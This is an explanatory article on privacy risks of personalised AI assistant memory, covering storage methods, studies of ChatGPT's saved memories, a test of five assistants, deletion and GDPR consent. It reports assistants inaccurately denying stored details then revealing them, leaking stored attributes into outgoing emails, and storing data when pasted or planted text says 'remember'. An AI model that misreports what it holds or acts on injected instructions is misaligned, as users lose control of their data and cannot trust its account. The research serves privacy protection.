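# Privacy risks of personalised dialogue systems: consent, on-device personalisation and leakage from user embeddings

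## What a personalised assistant keeps about its user

A personalised assistant is a language-model dialogue system that stores information about its user and draws on it in later conversations. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and the companion app Replika. The companies that run these assistants and hold their data (the providers) call the stored information memory. It saves people from repeating themselves, but it also leaves a lasting record of things they mentioned in passing. Researchers who work on the privacy risks study whether users agreed to that record and who can access it, including people who hold only numbers computed from the users' words.

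Most of the record is personal data, which EU law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A note that a user lives in Lyon is personal data if it is stored in an account under her name. A note about her medication falls under stricter rules, because EU law treats data about health as special-category data, along with data about religion, sexual orientation and political opinion.

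### From a conversation to a memory

Ana, an invented user, teaches at a school in Lyon. In May she types, "I'm taking my class to Annecy for three days. What should I pack? I'll need to keep my insulin cool." The app passes her message to the language model, which writes a packing list.

Chatting almost never changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, as Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer for the law firm ZwillGen. Providers may use chats to train later models, but that is a separate process with its own setting. Within one conversation, the app sends the model the earlier messages again with each new one. If Ana opens a new conversation the next day, the model receives nothing about Annecy unless the app saved something and adds it to the new conversation.

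Software has to choose what to save, and it usually uses a language model to do so. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models use stored memories, describes ChatGPT as extracting facts at each turn of a conversation and Claude as doing so at the end of a session. The first version of ChatGPT's memory needed a strong cue, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. According to *Dreaming*, an OpenAI post from June 2026, that version has largely given way to a background process that reviews many past chats and rewrites the memories without any request from the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July is rewritten after the trip to say that they went.

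When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), it undertook to steer ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked. Its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers. A user who mentions insulin to either assistant should probably expect that detail to be available later, because both can draw on past conversations even if no saved note records it. ChatGPT keeps a conversation in the user's history unless the user deletes it, while Gemini by default deletes it after 18 months.

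In August Ana asks for a packing list for Lisbon and mentions nothing about her health. Software now has to bring the right memories back, and the simplest method is to bring all of them. Pulipaka and colleagues write it as

p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the full set of stored statements about the user, q is the new question, and the bars mean joining one text to the other. The result, p, is the prompt that the model reads. They take this to be how many deployed assistants work, partly because users have coaxed the hidden instructions out of several of them.

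The other method is to search the stored memories using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. "Keep my insulin cool" and "storing diabetes medication in hot weather" would get similar lists, while "timetable for the spring term" would get a quite different one. The software computes an embedding a for each memory and b for the question, then scores each pair by cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the two embeddings, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Only memories that score above some threshold go into the prompt.

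Searching keeps irrelevant facts away from the model, but it also misses many relevant ones. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the PersistBench questions that call for a stored fact. With the whole list in the prompt, models failed to make full use of the helpful memories 23.3% of the time on average. With a similarity threshold of 0.5, they failed 71.3% of the time. A person would see at once that Ana's insulin matters when she packs for Lisbon, but a question about packing does not look much like a sentence about insulin, so a search can miss it. That gives providers a practical reason to include everything, but then the prompt also mentions her insulin when she wants help with a letter to parents. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response and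 does not search the history every time.

If retrieval works as intended, the Lisbon list includes an insulated pouch. OpenAI demonstrates the feature with a trip plan built around a user's liking for wildlife photography and insistence on strong air conditioning, both of which came up in earlier chats.

### Four forms of storage

Memory can take the form of a readable profile, an index of past chats, a user embedding or an adapter.

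A profile is a list or summary of facts in ordinary sentences. Ana's might contain "User teaches at a school in Lyon" and "User takes insulin". Some systems keep a flat list. Hannoon and colleagues tried sorting the entries under headings, so that the insulin entry goes under health and then medications. ChatGPT has had a list of separate saved memories and, since June 2026, a summary that the background process keeps up to date. Loomba and Leong compare this kind of storage to a conventional database of personal information, with the usual duties to secure it and to correct it on request. In their example of a wrong entry, someone with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concludes that the allergy has gone.

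An index of past chats stores the text of the conversations in passages, with an embedding for each passage. Ana's would have a row with her sentence about keeping insulin cool, the date, and an embedding of several hundred or more numbers beginning, say, 0.021, −0.114, 0.067. Nobody can read these numbers by eye, but an embedding is not encryption, and an attacker may be able to recover the words from it. Researchers call this embedding inversion.

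Unlike an ordinary embedding, which represents a passage of text, a user embedding represents a person. It consists of one or more lists of numbers that developers adjust, using the person's history, until the model gives answers that suit that person. These numbers contain no readable text, but if Ana's history is full of questions about carbohydrates, they may still encode that. The model processes them along with her question, and they affect its hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing a text. For example, the hidden state for the word "insulin" in Ana's message also reflects the sentence around it. The computer normally discards hidden states after the answer, but anyone who captured them could try to infer Ana's condition from them.

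An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on one user's data and added to a shared model. Ana's might be trained on two years of her school reports and her corrections to the assistant's drafts. The shared model stays the same for everyone, and her adapter, perhaps tens of megabytes, makes it write more like her.

According to their providers, ChatGPT and Gemini rely on readable text and past chats for personalisation. User embeddings and adapters appear mainly in research systems and in designs for personalising a model on the user's own phone.

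### How memory features arrived

In 2018, researchers at Facebook released PersonaChat, an early dataset for personalised chatbots. It contains conversations between paid participants who each played a character described in about five short sentences. Chatbots trained on it could keep to a character, whereas earlier ones often contradicted themselves. The descriptions were fictional, so they put nobody's privacy at risk. Assistants now use a similar technique with real users, giving the model a few plain statements about the person along with the conversation.

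OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, launched it that April and extended it to free accounts in September. In April 2025, it let ChatGPT draw on all past chats as well as its list of saved memories. Google's Gemini began using past chats by default in selected countries in August 2025 (9to5Google, 2025). In February 2026, 9to5Google reported that the feature was reaching free users everywhere except Europe.

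Default settings depend on where the user lives. According to the May 2025 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the chat-history feature was off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Elsewhere, paying users who already had memory on received it automatically. Free users got a lighter version a month later, and those in Europe saw a prompt to turn it on. OpenAI's current help page gives no default for personal accounts. In its healthcare workspaces, the newer memory is off by default, and OpenAI says customers should not enter patients' health information when they use it.

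Google took the opposite course when it reached Europe. Its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, from April 2026, states that memory is on by default. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports the same for Europe generally, but heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* describes memory as working if users have activated it, so it is unclear whether Ana would find it on by default in Lyon. Google names consent as its legal basis for Memory under EU and UK law, which seems at odds with turning it on by default. Access to Gmail, Photos and other apps is a separate choice, and Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* states that it is off until the user turns it on.

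The same launch added import tools that let a user ask another assistant for a summary of what it has stored and paste the answer into Gemini, or upload a whole chat history as a file. Two providers can therefore hold the same sentence about insulin, and deleting it from ChatGPT does not delete it from Gemini.

### Who could learn it

Suppose Ana tells an assistant that she takes insulin because she wants a better packing list. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's influential theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy is kept when information flows as the norms of its original setting allow. Ana's doctor can tell her pharmacist about the insulin within those norms. A message about coach times that reveals it to her head teacher would violate them, even if no one has broken into any system.

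Someone can also predict a trait from data that does not state it, which is called attribute inference. Suppose Ana had never mentioned insulin but often asked about the carbohydrates in canteen meals and late-opening pharmacies near her hotel. A stranger who read those questions could make a good guess that she has diabetes. Loomba and Leong note that California's consumer privacy law also treats inferences a company uses to profile someone as personal information.

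Four parties could learn something about Ana that they should not, and the form of storage makes a large difference to how easily.

| Form of storage | The provider | Another person on the account | Someone the assistant writes to | A thief of the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable profile | Reads it directly | Reads it in settings, or asks | Most exposed: the whole list may be in the prompt | Reads it directly |
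| Index of past chats | Reads the stored chats | Asks about earlier conversations | Sees only what a search brought up | Reads the chats, or must rebuild them if only embeddings leaked |
| User embedding | Must infer traits | Gets hints from the answers | Gets hints at most | Must infer traits, and needs to know which model it fits |
| Adapter | Can run the adapted model and question it | Gets hints from the answers | May see phrases from the training data | Needs a copy of the shared model as well |

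The provider can read a user's data without an attack because it stores that data. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of chats to improve the service. The company disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes her activity. It advises users not to type anything confidential they would not want a reviewer to see.

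A partner who picks up Ana's unlocked laptop could ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which hide chosen conversations behind a PIN or the device's lock. Locking a chat does not remove details already saved to memory from it, so the insulin Ana mentioned could still come up in an ordinary conversation.

Letters and emails are a newer way for personal details to get out. Since June 2026, paying ChatGPT users with Gmail or Outlook connected have been able to send an email without leaving the chat. If Ana asks for a note to the head teacher about the trip and approves it without reading closely, the head teacher also receives any stray line about refrigeration. Web searches can also disclose stored details such as dietary preferences, because ChatGPT may use them to word a query. A web page may contain instructions telling the assistant to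 send the user's data elsewhere, and OpenAI offers an optional Lockdown Mode that restricts web access to reduce that risk.

An attacker who copies the provider's database gets the stored data of every user at once. The attacker can read profiles directly, but if the provider stored only embeddings or adapters, the harm depends on how much personal information can be recovered from them.

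## What assistants record, what users can see, and what deletion removes

What a thief could learn about a user from a copied database depends on how much the assistant saved and how much the user managed to delete. Outside researchers have measured both in assistants that people use every day. Some studied chat histories donated by real users, and others opened accounts for invented people.

### Entries that nobody asked for

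People in the EU have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) relied on that right in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* to find out what ChatGPT's memory contained. They recruited 80 regular users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, and donated a copy of their conversation history. Forty-eight lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, and 27 in the United States.

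The donated files record every change to the saved memories. To save something, the model calls an internal tool named bio, which returns a fixed confirmation phrase. The researchers searched for that phrase, then traced the message links back to the text the model had saved and the user's message just before it. If Ana had taken part, they might have found "User takes insulin" next to her question about packing for Annecy. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the participants.

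They then checked those user messages for words that signal a request, such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages (4%) contained one, so ChatGPT saved the other 96% without a detected request.

A keyword search misses requests such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" and wrongly counts questions such as "do you remember the name of that film?" The published trigger words are also English, although most participants lived in countries where people mainly speak another language. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched more carefully through 7,051 saved memories from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and counted misspelt phrases that were at least 80% similar to a listed one. They chose 80% after reading 200 messages, because a lower threshold flagged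 casual questions and a higher one missed obvious typos. They classed 4.64% of the entries as requested and 95.36% as automatic.

Two research groups studied different users with different word lists and got results within a percentage point of each other, so it seems safe to conclude that people rarely ask ChatGPT to remember something. Neither group asked participants whether they minded it remembering things without being asked. Some may be pleased, such as someone who mentions being vegetarian while asking for recipes.

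OpenAI's descriptions of saved memories differ. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes them as details the user has "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. Its main help page also includes details that OpenAI says ChatGPT saves as useful context, and these make up nearly everything in the donated data. ChatGPT sometimes displays a notice when it updates memory, but Zaman and Hoque did not see one every time in their own tests.

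### What the entries contain

Because 2,050 entries were too many to label by hand, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label them using the definitions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It marked 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data. Health was the most common special category, present in 61% of the special-category entries. Among the 65 people with any saved memories, 59 had at least one entry with personal data and 35 had at least one with special-category data.

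The 28% figure is too low under a literal reading of the legal definition, which would cover even a note about Ana's taste in music. GPT-4o seems to have used a narrower definition, based on details in the entry itself such as a name, an address or a revealing personal fact. Names appeared in 41% of the entries it marked.

The labels are also shaky. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries themselves and agreed with each other 88% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with them 74% of the time on average, or 73% in the workshop version by Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Suppose the people and the model had each marked 28% of entries as personal data and 7% as special-category data, but had picked them at random. They would have agreed on

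0.28² + 0.72² ≈ 60% of entries for personal data, and
0.07² + 0.93² ≈ 87% for special-category data,

which averages 73%. If the 100 entries resembled the rest, the agreement that the researchers report is about what chance would produce. The model may therefore have marked many of the wrong entries, and the true shares could be well above or below 28% and 7%.

GPT-4o was better at identifying psychological content, agreeing with the human labellers 93% of the time. It found such content in 52% of entries. The label covers mental states such as emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs. About three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, such as liking a band. Other entries were much more intimate. One recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that someone feared failure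 in career decisions. EU law does not list loneliness or fear of failure among its special categories, but many people would consider them more private than their postcode.

The researchers also checked the entries' accuracy and report that 84% were directly grounded in what users had written. That number comes from counting how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's text. The overlap was 47% with the message that triggered the entry and 63% with all the user's messages in that conversation. It reached 84% only when the comparison text also included the user's earlier saved memories, and longer texts tend to share more words with any entry.

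GPT-4o also rated how well the user's history supported each memory entry. It judged 77% of entries to be stated or paraphrased, 14% to be reasonable inferences, 5% to have weak support and 4% to have none. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see. In one of the weak cases, a user had asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Because most entries are faithful to what people typed, the memory is more useful, but a leak of it would also be more damaging. The same researchers built a prototype, Attribution Shield, that rewrites users' questions to reveal less about them.

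### Health details in chats and in memory

Zaman and Hoque focused mainly on health, comparing what people typed with what ChatGPT kept. They used 179,057 conversations that 1,057 people had donated by February 2026. Software first removed names, places and contact details from the text. They then ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on their own computers so that no other company would receive the chats. The model classified each conversation and each group of saved memories as one of seven types of health information and scored its risk from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant no personal health data, 2 lifestyle habits or details such as age, 3 active symptoms, 4 a named clinic or doctor, and 5 a patient number or a stigmatised condition such as HIV or addiction.

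The model detected health information in 21.31% of conversations and in 41.11% of ChatGPT's memory entries, about twice the share. But scores of 4 or 5 were about equally common, at 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memory entries.

The model's scores contradict that reading. Of the 2,899 memory entries that the model labelled as health disclosures, 62% contained only what the researchers call socio-demographic proxies, meaning age, gender or occupation mentioned in connection with a health question. The same model gave 5,760 of all 7,051 entries a score of 1, which its instructions define as containing no personal health data. Only the other 1,291 could have been scored as containing any, so at least 1,608 of the entries labelled as health disclosures also had a score of 1. By the scores, about 18% of memory entries contain health information, slightly less than the share for conversations.

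Other choices affect the totals too. The model was instructed to assume that anyone who mentions a symptom or drug is describing themselves unless they say otherwise. If Ana looked up antihistamine doses before taking thirty children into a meadow, she would be counted as a patient. Removing place names may have hidden some clinics, which would lower the totals. Two researchers reviewed 200 cases and judged the model right in 94% of them, but they could see its answers while judging, which tends to raise agreement.

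The individual entries are more persuasive than the percentages. Zaman and Hoque replaced the identifying details in the examples they published but kept the form of the entries. In one, a few remarks about feeling ill became an entry about a persistent dry cough and a low evening fever. Another noted outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. A third combined a 52-year-old's work on a family farm with a local rehabilitation programme for severe depression, which would be enough to identify the person in a small town. Zaman and Hoque consider this a breach of contextual integrity, because someone who asks about a cough doesn't expect the information to be kept after the question is answered. Their argument is good, but they did not count how often a passing complaint was recorded as a lasting trait.

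Both studies of donated data cover the older list of saved memories. By September 2026 OpenAI had made the newer summary the default, and as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the files users can download no longer contain the memory entries. Researchers who want to repeat the work on current accounts will need another way to get the memory data.

### Five assistants and two invented users

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested what assistants store about their users. They invented two people and gave each of them 83 attributes, from a legal name and bank details to mental health, drug use and political views. They chose unusual values, so that an assistant that named the right one had almost certainly stored it. A language model then wrote everyday chats, with typing errors, in which these people mentioned their attributes while asking for help with a budget or an email.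 In June and July 2026, software typed the chats into free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and Replika.

To find out what each assistant had kept, the researchers deleted the chat history but left the separate memory in place. They then read the memory page in the settings, if there was one, asked the assistant "What do you remember about me?" and then asked about each attribute in turn. They counted an attribute as stored if any of these checks revealed it. Another model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers and matched human judgement on 99% of a 500-answer sample.

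They repeated the exercise with chats in which the user pasted in a document or email containing words such as "remember" and asked for a summary or a rewrite. For example, Ana might paste in her notes for the term, including the line "Remember: diabetes check-up on 12 June", and ask the assistant to tidy them up. The line is a note to herself, but a model processes her notes and her instructions as one stream of text and can treat the line as an instruction to save the information.

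| Assistant | Stored, ordinary chats | Shown on memory page | Given when asked "What do you remember about me?" | Stored, pasted text with "remember" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 84.3% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | 42.2% | about 47% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | none | 18.1% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | none | 16.9% | 44.6% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 47.0% |

All the figures are shares of the 83 attributes, and Replika's storage figures are derived from Jarin and colleagues' averages. ChatGPT kept 67 attributes from ordinary chats, including 91% of those about health. Claude kept the fewest attributes but kept all the financial ones.

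Pasted text raised storage for four of the five assistants, by 25 percentage points in Copilot's case. It also led assistants to store sensitive details that their defaults had kept out. Claude had stored no names, email addresses or other identifiers from ordinary chats, but it stored half of them when they appeared in pasted text. Gemini went from storing none of the "sensitive events", such as a divorce or an arrest, to storing all of them. The word "remember" may not explain the whole increase, since the pasted versions were also shorter and packed the details together. An attacker could plant a line containing that word in a web page or email that the user is likely to paste.

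Jarin and colleagues inferred what each assistant had stored from its answers. They counted an attribute as stored if the assistant gave it correctly even once, so ChatGPT scored 80.7% although only 35% of its answers to the specific questions gave the right value. An assistant could also store a detail without revealing it. Copilot denied having a birth date when asked directly, then revealed it in response to a less direct prompt. With its chat history still in place, Replika never gave the user's legal name when asked plainly, but did so 75% of the time when the researchers added urgency or a story about why they needed it. Claude's low figures may therefore reflect withheld details as well as a small memory. The study used only two invented people, so small differences, such as Gemini's two-attribute lead over Claude in ordinary chats, are not meaningful. The gap between ChatGPT and the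 others is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

Gemini was the only assistant that would send an email by itself during the tests, so the researchers used it to see whether stored details could leave the account. They counted an attribute as leaked if it arrived in the recipient's inbox and had not come up in the current conversation. Of the 83 attributes, 59 leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and treatment after a miscarriage. The overall leak rate was 31.9%, but the rate for identifiers was 10%. Jarin and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. They wrote the prompts to provoke leaks, so the rate for someone like Ana, writing to her head teacher, is probably lower.

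### What users can see

Users who check an assistant's memory on its settings page may see only part of it. ChatGPT's page showed 39.8% of the attributes, while the specific questions drew out 71.1%, a gap of 31 percentage points. The average gap across the five assistants was 21 points, but the assistants differed widely. Gemini and Copilot displayed no list, so everything they revealed counted as hidden. Claude's page showed as many attributes as the specific questions did, though not quite the same ones.

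Asking the assistant what it remembers revealed less than the page did for ChatGPT and Claude, and slightly more for Replika. Copilot and Gemini had no list to read, so asking was the only way to get an overview. In every case, the specific questions revealed more than the general one, by 19 percentage points on average.

OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that it does not display individually. ChatGPT can also list the sources it used under an answer, with a warning that they may not show every factor. So if Ana finds nothing about insulin in her summary, she cannot conclude that ChatGPT has forgotten it. She could ask whether it knows of any medication she takes, but Copilot's denial about the birth date shows that a "no" would be unreliable.

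Jarin and colleagues call the undisplayed part internal memory. Their method cannot determine what it consists of. It could be a store that the provider keeps out of view, or passages from the deleted chats that an index had not yet dropped. The difference matters to users because leftover passages should disappear without any action on their part.

Claude's memory has changed since the tests. On 25 August 2026, Anthropic began letting users see everything Claude remembers, topic by topic, and edit or delete it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* explains that Claude now saves these topics during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards. Health, religion, politics and similar subjects stay out of memory unless the user switches them on. Anthropic's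 *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says users will get a notice each time Claude saves something on one of those subjects, and that Claude won't store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

Under those rules, Claude would not save by default that Ana uses insulin, so her Lisbon packing list would not include an insulated pouch. ChatGPT has moved the other way on what users can see, from a list of individual entries to a summary, although some users can switch back.

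### What deletion removes

For the last part of their test, Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the stored memories, using the controls that any user has. They waited 48 hours and asked all the questions again. Their leakage rate is the number of answers that gave the right value divided by the number of answers. It is a share of answers and not of attributes, so it cannot be set against the storage figures. It can be set against the answers to the same specific questions when the researchers had deleted the chats but not the memories:

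| Assistant | Ordinary chats, memory kept | Ordinary chats, memory deleted | Pasted text, memory kept | Pasted text, memory deleted | Average of all tests after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
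| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

The average in the last column also covers the indirect and high-pressure prompts, which usually drew out less from ChatGPT.

Deletion worked well for Claude and Gemini. After ordinary chats, however, deleting ChatGPT's saved memories reduced its correct answers to specific questions by only about a quarter. The details that survived included a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, a US work visa and an estrangement from parents. ChatGPT might have guessed someone's gender or household size, but it is hard to see how it could have guessed ulcerative colitis. Testing an account that had never received the details would have shown how often it guessed correctly.

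Copilot kept almost everything in one condition and almost nothing in the other, so its results are hard to interpret as a measure of one deletion system. One failed deletion on one account could produce that pattern, and nobody can rule it out with two invented people per assistant.

Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable during the tests, so the researchers repeated the steps they had used to delete the chats. The share of correct answers still fell from 10.3% to zero. If the controls did not change, a delay in deletion is one plausible explanation, and it may also account for some of the leakage from the other assistants.

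The 48-hour wait is short compared with the periods that providers publish. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* both allow 30 days for permanent deletion, and Anthropic's page also lists several longer periods. Google's privacy notice (2025) gives the relevant limits for Gemini.

| Data | How long the provider may keep it |
|---|---|
| A deleted ChatGPT conversation | 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons. The limit does not cover chats that OpenAI has already separated from the account |
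| A deleted ChatGPT saved memory | Up to 30 days in logs for safety and debugging |
| Details ChatGPT drew from past chats | 30 days after the user turns off the chat-history setting |
| A deleted Claude conversation | 30 days |
| Claude chats that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| Claude chats flagged for breaking the rules | Up to 2 years, and 7 years for the safety scores |
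| Gemini chats that a human reviewer has read | Up to 3 years, disconnected from the account |
| Gemini chats with activity saving off | Up to 72 hours |

Jarin and colleagues tested the assistants two days after deletion, four weeks before the 30-day limit, so their results do not show that OpenAI or Anthropic broke a published schedule. But a schedule for erasing stored data does not explain why the assistant could still use it. The model should not have access to a copy in a debugging log, and OpenAI says that deleting a saved memory prevents its use in future personalisation. OpenAI also says that changes can take time to spread, which is why the researchers waited two days. Asking the same questions on day 31 would show whether the deletion was slow or had failed.

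For ChatGPT, the memory summary is another possible cause. OpenAI announced this feature in June for paying users in the US and said it would extend it to free accounts over the following weeks. The researchers' published steps cover chats and saved memories but do not mention the summary. If the test accounts received the feature during the study, a summary could have remained after the researchers' deletions.

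Some controls that look like deletion leave the data in place. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to bring up a subject but does not delete the source. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*, Claude users who switch memory off can either pause it, which keeps the stored memories without using them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them, including those attached to projects.

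### Why one remark is hard to delete

Suppose that in September Ana decides she no longer wants ChatGPT to retain information about her insulin, which she mentioned in one sentence in May. EU law lets her ask OpenAI to erase the information, but she would like to delete it herself.

A user who wants ChatGPT to forget that she takes insulin starts by deleting her conversation about Annecy. The saved memory "User takes insulin" remains, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats. If she deleted only the memory, ChatGPT could still draw on the conversation, so she needs to delete both. She also needs to find the August conversation about Lisbon, in which only the assistant mentioned insulin, when it suggested a pouch. If she saved the packing list from that chat as a file, it stays in a separate library after she deletes the chat. If she emailed the list to herself and has connected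 her Gmail account, her email holds a copy too. OpenAI's help page tells users to check the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, the file library and connected apps.

Ana can at least search for those copies. The summary is harder, because a model wrote it and may have changed the words. It could now describe her as planning her travel around something that needs refrigeration, and a search for "insulin" would not find that. To remove the information reliably, the software would need a record of which messages each sentence came from, and a sentence may draw on several. New memories may also reuse text from old ones. Dash and colleagues suspected this when they saw the overlap between entries and earlier text rise from 63% to 84% once they included previous memories, although the longer comparison text accounts for some of that rise. A provider could avoid the problem by replacing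 the summary with a new one written from the remaining chats. That takes more computing, and it works only if Ana has found every chat that mentions the subject.

Deleting a row from the index of past chats is simple, as long as the deletion covers the text, the embedding and any backups.

If a provider trained an adapter on Ana's chats, the adapter contains no separate record of her sentence that could be deleted. The sentence slightly changed a large number of weights, as did everything else she had written. Jarin and colleagues note that removing information from model weights requires retraining or special editing techniques, and they quote draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator accepts that erasure may mean "deleting the model altogether". That would be drastic for a model that millions of people share, but the provider can quite practically discard Ana's own adapter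 and train another without affecting anyone else, as long as it has kept the rest of her data.

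## Consent and the other legal grounds for keeping memories

The GDPR gives Ana the right to ask for erasure and determines whether a provider may keep memories about her at all. It protects people in the EU even when the company holding their data is American. The company needs a legal ground for each purpose it uses the data for, and storing data counts as using it. Of the GDPR's six grounds, three could plausibly support an assistant's memory: the user's consent, a contract with the user, and the provider's legitimate interests.

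### What makes consent valid

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The provider must be able to prove that the user agreed, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Ana's consent is free if she can refuse memory without losing anything that doesn't depend on it. If she refuses, her Lisbon packing list will lack the insulated pouch, but that doesn't make her choice less free, because the suggestion depends on memory. If the provider wrote no packing lists until she accepted memory, her consent would not be free, because the provider can write them without it.

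Consent covers only the purposes that the provider described when it asked. If the consent screen mentioned only better answers, a user who accepted has not agreed to let the provider train a new model on her chats. She also needs to know who will hold the data, what they will keep and that she can withdraw her consent.

Unambiguous consent requires a statement or a clear action. Silence and inactivity don't count, and in 2019 the EU Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked cookie box doesn't either. A memory feature that is on by default has the same defect, so Google will find it hard to rely on consent wherever its memory works this way.

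The 96% of ChatGPT memories saved without a detected request could still rest on valid consent, because a user can agree once to a feature that then saves memories automatically. But users would have to know that the feature works this way. OpenAI's help page would not help to show that they knew, because it describes saved memories as details people "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember.

Some assistants let users pause memory, but the stored facts stay on file. If consent was the provider's only ground for keeping them, a pause is not enough when a user withdraws that consent, because storage still counts as use. The provider would have to delete the facts.

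### Contract and legitimate interests

A provider may use data that it needs to carry out a contract with the user. It has to process Ana's message about Annecy to write the list she asked for, but that doesn't obviously justify keeping the message until August. In a 2023 judgment about Meta, the owner of Facebook, the Court of Justice held that the use must be objectively indispensable to the contract. It doubted that personalised content met that standard, since Meta could offer its social network without it. ChatGPT also works with memory off. A companion app that people choose because it remembers them would have a better argument that its contract requires keeping memories.

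Legitimate interests allow a company to use personal data without asking for consent, unless the person's interests and rights outweigh the company's interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains how to apply this ground to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion ranks no legal ground above another and leaves companies to identify the right one. A company relying on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test, which the memory "User teaches at a school in Lyon" can illustrate.

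The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The Board gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users, so a provider should pass this step easily.

Keeping the data must then be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would serve the same interest. A provider would need to explain why it would not be enough to save facts only on request, delete them after a few months or store them on the user's phone. Convenience alone is a weak reason, but the loss of quality when assistants retrieve too little might be a better one.

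Finally, the provider weighs its interest against Ana's, taking into account what she could reasonably expect. The Board tells authorities to look at what the company told people, the nature of the service and the setting in which it collected the data. Most users would probably expect an assistant with a visible memory feature to remember their job and taste in music, but they may not expect it to keep a remark about feeling lonely. Because loneliness is not special-category data, this weighing may be the main legal protection for such entries.

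A provider that relies on consent must ask Ana before it saves anything, while one that relies on legitimate interests may begin without asking and leave it to her to object. If she objects, the provider must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

### Insulin and inferred traits

An ordinary legal ground isn't enough to keep a memory about Ana's insulin, because the GDPR prohibits the use of special-category data, such as health data, unless an exception also applies. Most of the ten exceptions are for settings such as hospitals, employment and public health. One covers information that a person has manifestly made public, which doesn't include a private chat. That usually leaves explicit consent.

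Explicit consent means that Ana expressly agrees to this use of her health data, for instance by ticking a box beside a sentence that names health information and says what the provider will do with it. Typing "I'll need to keep my insulin cool" does not give explicit consent. Read strictly, the law requires an exception even for writing the Annecy list, which is awkward because she clearly wants help. "Remember that I take insulin" comes much closer to explicit consent to storage, as long as she already knows who will keep the information and why. Claude's current rule, which keeps health information out of memory unless the user switches it on, fits the law better than saving first and offering deletion later. Whether switching it on counts as explicit consent depends on the wording beside the switch.

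The stricter rules also apply if Ana never mentioned insulin and software inferred her diabetes from her other questions. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner can disclose special-category data, because readers can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In the Meta case, it added that neither the company's intentions nor the accuracy of the information matters. The note "User probably has diabetes" would therefore need an exception even if Ana didn't have diabetes. She can hardly have consented to a conclusion she doesn't know about, unless the provider asked her beforehand about health inferences in general.

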